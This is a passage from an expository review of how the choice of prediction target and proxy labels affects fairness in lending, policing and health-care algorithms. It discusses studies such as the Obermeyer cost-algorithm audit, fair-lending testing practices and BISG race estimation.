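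Somebody still has to choose which care to assume when predicting a patient's risk. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk of dying at home and 28% in hospital, while another has a 10% risk at home and 2% in hospital. A model that ranks patients by their risk at home puts the first ahead, but a hospital bed reduces the second patient's risk by 8 percentage points and the first's by only 2. Tal accepts that doctors may need a separate prediction for each treatment. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so the predictions depend on comparing patients who got different care, and confounding can distort those comparisons.

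### When more predictors make decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that adding a predictor can make a model's decisions worse when the label is a proxy. In the symptom example, postal codes help the model predict which needs doctors will record, but make its decisions about care worse. This matters because modellers often give a model every predictor they have, assuming that extra information can't hurt.

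Their theorem compares two models of the same proxy, one that uses predictors *X* and one that also uses *Z*. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error, measured on the true outcome, by

*V* − 2*C*

Here *V* is the average variance that *Z* adds to the predictions for people with the same *X*. *C* is the average covariance, among those people, between the new predictions and the true outcome. *V* is never negative, and a useful predictor spreads the scores out. The error goes up unless that spread follows the true outcome closely enough.

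If *Z* is a single predictor that enters the model linearly and changes its predictions, this implies that leaving *Z* out is better when, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is unrelated to the true outcome or is related to the true outcome and the proxy in opposite directions. Leaving *Z* out can also be better when it is related to both in the same direction, because including it still does harm if *C* is less than half of *V*. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, more information helps, as is usually assumed.

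Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain how policing could produce opposite signs. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a tenth in another. Two past arrests then suggest that a person has committed about four offences in the first neighbourhood, or about 20 in the second. If people in both areas are otherwise equally prone to offend, the person with two arrests in the heavily policed area is less likely to offend again than the person with two arrests in the other. That person may still be more likely to be arrested again, because any new offence is five times as likely to lead to an arrest.

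In a stylized model, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set three links at 0.4: between policing and arrests, between offending and arrests, and between past and future offending. If the neighbourhood has no effect on offending, their equations imply that adding it as a predictor raises the correlation between predictions and later arrests from 0.22 to 0.41, but lowers the correlation with later offending from 0.16 to 0.03. A developer who tested both models on arrest data would choose the one that barely predicts offending.

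They then turned to 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. A simple model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and a complex one also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Since nobody can observe all offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how it relates to the district. In their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending again if the district makes no difference. If the district's coefficient is −0.5, the chance falls to 31% for the same person arrested in a heavily policed district. The simple model ranked people better whenever that coefficient was negative, and the complex one did better once it was sufficiently positive. Nobody can tell from the simulation which case holds in the county, so a developer who includes the district is relying on a belief about crime that can't be tested with arrest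 records.

In their medical example, which does not rely on a simulated outcome, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the patient data behind the well-known audit of a health algorithm that predicted cost. They trained two models to predict future cost, a complex one with 150 predictors and a simple one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic variables but kept current health. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the simple model enrolled more of these high-need patients, and also more Black patients. The comparison is still limited, because a count of chronic diseases depends on diagnosis and may miss people who rarely see a doctor.

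Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues' advice to use every informative characteristic assumes that the designer knows roughly how large the bias is, so it need not conflict with these results. In the symptom example, a designer who knew the recording rates could divide group A's 45% by 0.9 and group B's 25% by 0.5 to get the correct 50% for both. A designer who doesn't know the rates, or can't legally treat the groups differently, may be safer leaving the predictor out. Leaving out race and ethnicity harmed patients in the diabetes study, but that study had a much better label.

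### Bounds in place of a single error rate

When outcomes are missing, an auditor can still calculate the range in which an error rate must lie. The bank in the first loan table approved 850 applicants, 40 of whom defaulted, and refused 150 whose outcomes it never saw. Its false positive rate is between zero, if all 150 would have defaulted, and 150 / 960, or about 16%, if all 150 would have repaid.

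| Assumption about refused applicants | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–16% | 21–100% | 81–96% |
| 1 to 10 times as likely to default as approved applicants | 9–15% | 36–85% | 82–88% |
| True outcomes, which the bank cannot see | 10% | 40% | 87% |

The first row is certain but nearly useless. The second is more informative, but only as credible as its assumption.

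*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for applicants with the same recorded traits, among whom a much smaller ratio is plausible. An auditor can also narrow the range with a second outcome that is available for everyone, such as default on a credit card. The auditor must then assume that the card record predicts the missing outcomes as well as it predicts the observed ones.

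Random assignment of cases to decision-makers can also narrow the range. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 18% of all her defendants are released and rearrested. If she had released everyone, the rearrest rate would have been between 18%, if none of the detained defendants were rearrested, and 28%, if all of them were. If courts assign cases at random, the same range applies to the defendants of stricter judges.

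Rambachan and colleagues tried the ratio method on 372,346 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. If applicants with and without loans had the same risk given their recorded traits, a simple credit score would have an AUC of 0.637. If those without loans could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, the AUC could be from 0.575, not much better than guessing, to 0.705.

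A comparison between income groups was more robust. The score's squared error was 24% larger for borrowers with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes, and the ranges for the two groups did not overlap until the permitted ratio reached 1.69. But Rambachan and colleagues found effectively no income gap in AUC, so the conclusion depends on the metric as well as on the missing outcomes.

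Discrimination law often requires a different comparison, between the current model and a possible replacement. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study a *fairness-accuracy frontier*. A model is on the frontier if no alternative can improve accuracy for either of two groups, or narrow the gap between them, without doing worse on another of these three measures. If the current model is off the frontier, a less discriminatory alternative exists by their definition.

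Their method assumes that every missing outcome would have shown the current model's decision to be correct. Suppose the model would refuse all 100 past applicants with the same recorded traits. The bank lent to 70 of them, 60 of whom repaid, and the outcomes of the other 30 are missing. Even if all 30 would have defaulted, refusing all 100 is right 40 times and wrong 60 times, so approving them all would be more accurate. If an alternative model that makes changes like this improves accuracy for both groups without widening the gap in approval rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. If no alternative passes this test, the current model could be on the frontier, but the data cannot show whether it is without further assumptions.

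This result covers yes-or-no outcomes, counts both kinds of mistake equally and measures fairness by selection rates. It also requires some observed repayments and defaults for every combination of recorded traits. That requirement fails where lenders have never lent to a given kind of applicant, so the method is weakest for the people most completely excluded in the past.

Analysts can replace the ranges with a single estimate if they assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded traits, those with missing outcomes are no different on average from the rest. If the bank lent to a quarter of the applicants with certain traits, each borrower in that group counts as four applicants. Liu and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail when decision-makers used interviews or documents that never entered the data, as the loan officer did in the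 confounding example. All of these methods deal with missing labels, and a bank can't use them to determine whether default was the right outcome to predict.

### The critique of predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that a whole class of systems shares these problems. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential examples, and chose eight consequential ones for case studies, including COMPAS and Upstart's lending model.

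One of their seven objections is that the target differs from what the decision-maker cares about. Employers want good performance but predict sales or client ratings, and a top seller may be rude to customers or unhelpful to colleagues. The developer's goal may also differ from society's, as when police want to issue more speeding tickets and the public wants safer roads. A related objection is that a good prediction may not identify whom to help. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave school, but if the reason is that the family is moving to another city, a dropout-prevention programme would do little for that student.

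Wang and colleagues report full or partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They selected those cases for their importance and documentation, so the result does not establish how serious the mismatch is across all 47. They also say that *some* mismatch is nearly always present, so a mismatch alone cannot show that a system should be abandoned. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" and put the burden of justification on developers. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they say instead that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise.

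People rely on proxies too. A recruiter cannot observe future performance and may judge it by a firm handshake or a familiar university. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that the people exercising it don't have to state their goals even vaguely. They also describe the case against bureaucratic rules, which are often crude and seldom tested. A written target at least gives critics something specific to challenge. But a vendor's bad proxy can affect applicants to every company that buys the product, while a recruiter's affects only the people she interviews.

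Comparing the accuracy of people and models on the label does not show which make better decisions. A doctor who looks for need will probably predict cost less well than a model trained on cost, but may still make better choices about which patients to select. Guerdan and colleagues note that experts often consider the broader outcome and can use information the model lacks. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more generally to treating machines as human decision-makers with the bias removed. They argue that bias often persists, and that decisions about people involve moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle.

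*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that workers and algorithms can complement each other. Outcomes improved when workers could see an algorithm's risk score, but the workers did not direct more investigations towards children with higher scores. They used other information to choose better among cases, so they would have failed a test of how closely they followed the score.

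## Interviews and fieldwork: how organisations choose what to predict

A finished model seldom shows why its builders chose one target variable over another. To find out, researchers have worked alongside modelling teams and interviewed the people who build, check and regulate models. Such studies can uncover reasons, routines and conflicts that datasets don't record. They can't establish how common a practice is, because they cover few organisations and only people willing to talk. They also can't measure the effect on applicants, because none of these researchers followed them.

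### A car-loan project that kept changing its target

Passi and Barocas's study draws on six months of fieldwork in 2017, when one of them worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company they call DataVector. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes. Their main case is a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit scores or short credit histories. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers.

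CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team settled on leads that brought the dealer business, which meant people who could get financing. Each dealer had its own approval process, so the first workable target was whether a particular dealer would finance a particular person, and the model would match people with dealers.

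The data scientists rejected this target because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the rest had little reason to start. They advised the business team to invest in collecting those decisions, but both teams also looked for something they could predict with the data they had. Credit scores seemed promising because dealers rely on them heavily. CarCorp couldn't get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads. The teams then planned to predict the range for the remaining leads.

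Suppliers divided the ranges differently, so that one might report 476–525 where another reported 451–500. To get round this, the team took up the business analysts' idea of predicting only whether a person's score was above 500. Market research, and to some extent word of mouth, suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. But many people were in the 476–525 range and could be on either side of 500. For them, the best models did little better than a coin flip. Free tax statistics for each postal area didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

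Each change of target also changed who might lose out. A matching model would have learned from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, but it would have given most people a chance with the dealer most likely to accept them. The credit-score model would have excluded anyone it predicted to score below 500, even if dealers had financed such people before, but it might have sent dealers applicants they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't call either version fairer, because that depends on whether one cares more about borrowers' opportunities or about dealers' biases.

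The change also redefined what counted as an error. If a local dealer would have financed a woman with a credit score of 480, failing to send her to that dealer is an error under the matching target, but leaving her out is a correct prediction under the credit-score target. Her lost loan would then not appear in any error rate. The analysts had proposed the cut-off to deal with inconsistent data, and excluding her would have been a side effect.

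Passi and Barocas report that the teams did not explicitly debate the ethical implications of their system. Fairness could have come up when staff defined a good lead, when they gave up on the dealers' records, or when the analysts proposed 500. Available data, cost and business needs shaped the target far more than anyone's moral views. No definition of a good lead in their account concerns whether the loan would be good for the borrower.

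Afterwards, the data scientist blamed the data. A business analyst blamed the population, since people have "a thousand reasons" for bad credit and CarCorp could observe few of them. He was explaining why the model couldn't separate people with credit scores above 500 from those below it, which had become a different question from why CarCorp couldn't find better leads. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in DataVector's other projects, but chose this one because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it.

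### Fixed standards for accuracy, flexible ones for meaning

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation elsewhere. They interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, who often compromised on whether a target captured what they cared about. Several were much stricter about predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 as the cut-off for continuing with a project.

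A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with a heart condition, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function. The model's inputs included biomarkers closely related to how the kidney outcome was defined, so its better performance may not have reflected much ability to predict the outcome in advance. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said the problem would matter more in a clinic.

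A standard metric can also hide a harm. A team building an essay-scoring tool at an education company adopted the field's most prominent accuracy measure, but the model that did best on it almost never gave the top mark of six. Some students made 30 to 60 attempts at an essay, trying to get a six. The team eventually chose a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of the top mark.

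Only one participant described abandoning a project over a flawed target. The model was meant to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had tested only people who already looked ill, and the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. Good performance on the available records hid this flaw, known as the selective-labels problem. The participant noticed it because of a personal interest in biostatistics. We can't tell from 15 interviews how many other teams miss the same flaw, since people can't report problems they never noticed.

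### Choosing a target with software

Automated tools now let a modeller try a dozen targets in the time it once took to try one. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment on how this affects people's choices. Unlike an interview study, the experiment could compare people who had different tools.

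The researchers recruited 48 science and engineering students who had completed at least a course or tutorial in machine learning. The participants imagined working for a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems, who would be offered therapy. The other was to find students whose academic performance had dropped, who would be offered tutoring. In both tasks, being flagged would help a student.

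Each task came with 10 survey answers that could serve as a target. For mental health, these ranged from frequently worrying about one's mental health to frequently shopping for groceries online. Participants could use one answer or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. The software trained a model on each target they tried and reported its sensitivity, the share of people with that recorded outcome whom the model identifies. A model could therefore score well by identifying online shoppers while missing students who needed therapy. Guo and colleagues chose the options so that the more relevant targets were harder to predict.

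They built four versions of the software. Each participant used two of them, one per task, so 24 people used each version.

| Version | How the software ranked its suggestions | Relevance of final choices | Sensitivity of final choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No suggestions | Lower | Higher |
| Performance First | By sensitivity | Lower | Higher |
| Relevance First | By estimated relevance | Higher | Lower |
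| Pareto Front | By both, starting with targets that no other target beat on both | Higher | Lower |

The baseline result is the most worrying, because nobody was guiding those participants. They started with relevant targets and moved towards ones that were easier to predict as the results came in. Guo and colleagues call this *performance bias*, and suggest that people optimize sensitivity because it is a number, while relevance has to be judged. Participants may not have noticed the change, since they rated their final choices as moderately relevant whichever version they used.

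The software estimated relevance with a language model that compared the wording of each target with that of the goal. By this measure, the baseline group's choices were 1.16 standard deviations less relevant than the Pareto Front group's. That figure probably overstates the software's benefit, because the Pareto Front group could see the scores later used to judge their choices. When Guo and colleagues used participants' own judgements of relevance instead, the difference shrank to 0.75 standard deviations and was just short of statistical significance. The difference between Performance First and Pareto Front remained significant.

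Displaying a relevance score may therefore help, but the score could also mislead. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that similar wording does not establish a real connection. A score like theirs might well rate health spending highly as a proxy for health need because the two phrases are alike. They also caution that experts may be less swayed by performance than students are, though several of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had firm cut-offs for performance and none for relevance.

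### How lenders test their models

US lenders have been legally required to avoid discrimination in credit for about 50 years, and have used scoring formulas for most of that time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first empirical account of how lenders test those formulas for discrimination. The researchers approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35: 11 engineers, 10 outside vendors and other third parties, seven lawyers and seven regulators. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their own work too favourably.

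Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually starts by rating a model's risk. A model that sets prices or approves loans gets more scrutiny than one whose output never reaches a customer.

Reviewers next check the model's variables for disparate treatment. They remove protected characteristics such as race, look for variables that correlate closely with them, and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Some lenders keep colour-coded lists, banning red variables, investigating yellow ones and accepting green ones.

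For the riskiest models, the team then tests for disparate impact. It may calculate an impact ratio, or it may divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of the scores. The team also decides whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. Regulators have never specified the tests or the thresholds, so lenders' practices vary widely. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often doesn't test models built from ordinary credit data, partly because staff aren't sure what they would change.

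Another lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate. If the model doesn't widen the historical gap between groups, the lender considers it low-risk. This resembles a check of calibration by group. Both methods rely on recorded defaults being accurate, and both leave out refused applicants.

Most testing covers only race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics, including age and national origin. An engineer said firms were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the others, because regulators seemed satisfied. A gap that affects older applicants could go unmeasured even at a lender with a mature testing programme. Lenders also often lack the data they would need, especially on disability. When lenders do test many groups, changing a model to help one group can widen the gap for another.

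### Guessing race from a name and an address

Outside mortgages, US rules generally bar lenders from collecting applicants' race, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). To test for racial disparities, lenders therefore estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises many lenders, published a paper indicating that lenders could use this method.

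BISG starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname. It multiplies each race's share by the fraction of that race's whole population that lives in the applicant's area, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. An applicant with that name lives in an area that is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching area figure gives 4 and 1.2, so the applicant has a 77% chance of being Black. If the area figures were reversed, the chance would be 12%. A Black applicant with this name who lives in a mostly white area will therefore usually count as white.

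The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames have no connection with where they live. Relatives who share a name and live near each other violate that assumption. But the bigger concern is what the mistakes do to a test for discrimination. Suppose a lender really approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75, and BISG sorts them as follows:

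| | Actually Black | Actually white | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants BISG labels Black | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Applicants BISG labels white | 5% | 95% | 79% |

The measured ratio is 64 / 79, or 0.81, so a lender would pass the four-fifths test when it should have failed. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for regression, which lenders often use to compare groups. Each label's estimate mixes the true figures for the people who carry that label, which tends to bring the groups' estimates closer together.

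The example assumes that mislabelled applicants are typical of their race, but often they aren't. If Black applicants in mostly white areas have higher incomes than other Black applicants and BISG labels them white, the people it still labels Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. The test can then exaggerate the gap. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies that found exaggerated gaps and later work that found understated ones. In their own data, which link North Carolina voters' self-reported race to local car-insurance premiums, the estimated gap could also be too large or too small.

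Lenders that estimate applicants' race usually either assign each person to a race once the estimated probability passes a threshold, or count each person partly towards several races. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites proofs that, under realistic assumptions, neither method converges on the true racial gap, however many applicants the lender adds. *STRATA* (2025) warns that lenders may understate disparities when BISG counts minority applicants as white.

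Black and colleagues add that BISG gives lenders a reason not to collect better data. Regulators accept it, so lenders avoid asking borrowers about their race even where they have the option.

### The wall between modellers and testers

Many lenders keep the people who build models apart from the people who test them for discrimination. Only the testers see data on race, real or estimated. Lenders fear that if modellers used such data, even to reduce a gap between racial groups, a court might call it disparate treatment. This reading of the law shapes how lenders work, though Black and colleagues disagree with it.

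At some firms, modellers can't see the test results either. One engineer said that colleagues whose model had failed "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. They made a change, sent the model back and waited. Another engineer left a company partly because the testing team was so reluctant to talk to modellers.

Some lenders have begun to let modellers test for bias, within limits. One gives them a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it. A lawyer there explained that with 150 attempts, modellers could work out the demographic information indirectly. Other lenders let the modelling team run its own bias tests once it has settled on its best-performing model.

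The wall also limits the search for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants relied on *drop-one analysis*, in which the tester removes one variable at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has narrowed. Several said this no longer works for complex models, which can often reconstruct a missing variable from the others. A few lenders instead use software that generates thousands of candidate models. Participants described changing inputs, settings and training methods, but none gave an example of predicting a different outcome.

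### Who decides how much accuracy to give up

Fair lending teams can recommend a fairer alternative to a lender's existing model, but the business side decides whether to use it. An executive can conclude that the fairer model isn't worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. The business side also decides how much performance a model may lose and still count as an alternative. The people responsible for the lender's profits therefore set the acceptable amount of error.

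Black and colleagues found that firms nearly always set this limit case by case. Some accepted a performance loss of 1–2%. Others, which a former regulator called "0 change" firms, accepted none. One participant described modellers whose baseline model scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from repayers, and who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49.

Another had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. In a test with 1,000 defaulters and 9,000 repayers, the model ranks nine million pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. A change of that size means it ranks nine of those pairs differently, which no lender could distinguish from chance.

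Participants also pointed out a double standard. A model's performance usually declines as the economy and the applicants change, and a lender may let it fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining the model. One participant asked why lenders tolerate such a loss when it results from neglect but not when it would narrow a racial gap. A lender could answer that it shouldn't add an avoidable loss to an unavoidable one, but that wouldn't justify refusing any loss at all to narrow the gap.

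The investigation of Upstart's lending model ended in a dispute over how to judge whether an alternative model performed comparably to the original. In its final report of March 2024, the law firm Relman Colfax said that Upstart had adopted nearly all its recommendations, including criteria for finding and adopting less discriminatory models. But Upstart said the alternative the firm proposed would lose too much accuracy. Upstart offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the gap, but the investigators did not validate this claim, according to the advocacy group Protect Borrowers. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes Relman Colfax's concern about testing programmes that require an alternative to match the original model exactly, regardless of uncertainty in the measurement.

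Under such a requirement, a lender can search for alternatives every year and never have to adopt one. Several participants in Black and colleagues' study described searches that served mainly to satisfy regulators. When a model has a disparate impact, the team often writes a memo that lists the model's variables, its performance and the reasons for rejecting any alternatives. Some lenders justify the disparity by its effect on profit or by noting that competitors use similar methods.

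### What supervision achieved

Even with these weaknesses, lenders do more than most companies, and participants attributed this mainly to supervision. Bank regulators and the CFPB can examine a lender's models without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer discriminated against them, and a job applicant rejected by a model may never suspect discrimination.

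A lawyer at one lender said that it searched for alternatives more "to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of concern about lawsuits. The lawyer added that without the legal risk, it wouldn't review its models for discrimination at all. A participant familiar with insurance, where regular testing was not required, had not seen firms do it and doubted that they would do it voluntarily. These accounts are good evidence of what motivates the teams, but they do not show that examinations led to more loans for the groups the law protects. Showing that would require data on applicants from before and after the examinations.

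Examinations sometimes uncovered gaps that lenders' own programmes had left in place. The law firm Orrick (2025) summarizes the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), in which examiners reported worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic credit card applicants than for white applicants. The CFPB suggested that how lenders developed or used their scoring models may have contributed.

Participants disagreed about whether regulators should be more specific. Some wanted regulators to set a number for the acceptable loss of performance, which would end many arguments with modellers. Others had used the lack of rules to try better methods, and a detailed rule might have made drop-one analysis the required method. Vague expectations also made it easier for reluctant lenders to do very little.

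Supervision also depends on who runs the agency. The CFPB announced in a memo that it would stop examining lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone, and later removed disparate impact from its lending rules. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the rule change, so they describe programmes that lenders built for examiners who may no longer ask about them.

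## Health records: what changes when the predicted outcome changes

A bank's records usually hold one outcome for each borrower, but a hospital's hold many for each patient, including bills, diagnoses, blood tests, X-rays and the patient's own account of pain. Researchers can therefore train models to predict different outcomes for the same patients and compare which patients each model would select.

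### An algorithm for choosing who gets extra care

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, so being flagged helps the patient. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

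Places in the programme are expensive, so health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Because benefit is hard to measure, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The algorithm's manufacturer used future medical spending as a proxy for need. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total cost in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for those who scored above the 55th.

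The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, so they could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Earlier research associates a blood sugar difference as large as the one in this study with a 30% difference in mortality.

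The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how this gap affected places in the programme. They replaced a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The proportion of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure measures the size of the disparity, and a health system shouldn't expect a better model to reach it. The simulation uses illnesses recorded after the algorithm produced its score, which no model could predict perfectly. It also never admits a sick white patient from below the threshold.

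A standard test for disparate impact would have missed the problem because it compares how often each group qualifies without accounting for how sick the patients are. Black patients had more chronic conditions on average than white patients, 1.9 against 1.2. They made up 12% of the records and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify, and on that test white patients would have appeared to be the disadvantaged group.

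### Why predicting cost looked accurate

The algorithm was trained to predict patients' costs, which tend to be higher for sicker patients, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. Its scores were roughly calibrated by race. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Spending on them was lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that even patients with equal bills could have unequal needs, because more of Black patients' spending went on emergencies such as complications of diabetes.

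Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases may also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the preventive care their doctors recommended than those assigned to white doctors.

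The manufacturer had reasons to choose cost. The programme aims partly to save money, and insurers already have reliable cost data. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the 10 most widely used algorithms, including this one, also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so it couldn't reveal a flaw in the proxy. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

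### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, using the same method and leaving race out of all three. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. They tested the models on patients held back from training and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

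| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness than those selected by predicted total cost, and for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which is the cost a care programme is meant to reduce. A health system that wanted both savings and better health would have had little reason to prefer predicting total cost.

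Doctors did not make up for the bias from the label. They had the final say on many patients, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their statistical test could not distinguish this difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

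After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Changing the label can therefore remove most of the measured gap without a new modelling technique. But the combined label included health, so some improvement on a health measure was likely. The paper describes plans for a future version of the product and has no results for patients who received care because of it.

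### How far the audit generalises

The manufacturer's replication partly answers the worry that one academic hospital might be unusual. It doesn't cover uninsured people, and the main audit compared only Black and white patients. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients than in white patients, the true gap is wider than the audit found. Nobody measured which patients would benefit most from the programme. The audit replaced a poor proxy for need with a better one but kept the assumption that need indicates benefit.

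Similar labels are common elsewhere in health care. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) reviewed four models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Readmission, like cost, measures the use of care, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek help. None of the validation studies they found had compared performance for Black and white patients. Their checklist identifies risks of bias but doesn't measure harm, so it can't show whether these models are as skewed as the cost algorithm.

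Direct evidence is scarce. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, a review for the US government, found 17 studies of how an algorithm affected racial disparities among 11,500 citations. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' reanalysis supports the audit's diagnosis of the cost label, but it used a synthetic version of the same hospital's data, so it can't show that the result holds elsewhere.

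Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, criticise many claims of unfairness in medical algorithms but accept this one, agreeing that cost is a poor proxy for need and that a better target can fix the problem in at least some cases. Their other examples show that changing the target doesn't always help the group one might expect.

The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take preventive drugs, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients. But Black people have higher rates of heart failure, which was not part of the predicted outcome. If a Black patient with a low score later developed heart failure, that didn't count as an error. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure. They also correct the overestimates of an older tool, which overstated risk for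 every racial group. Switching from that tool to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer US adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. Coots and colleagues note that many of these people are close to the treatment threshold and may lose little, but finding out would require estimating the benefit of treatment.

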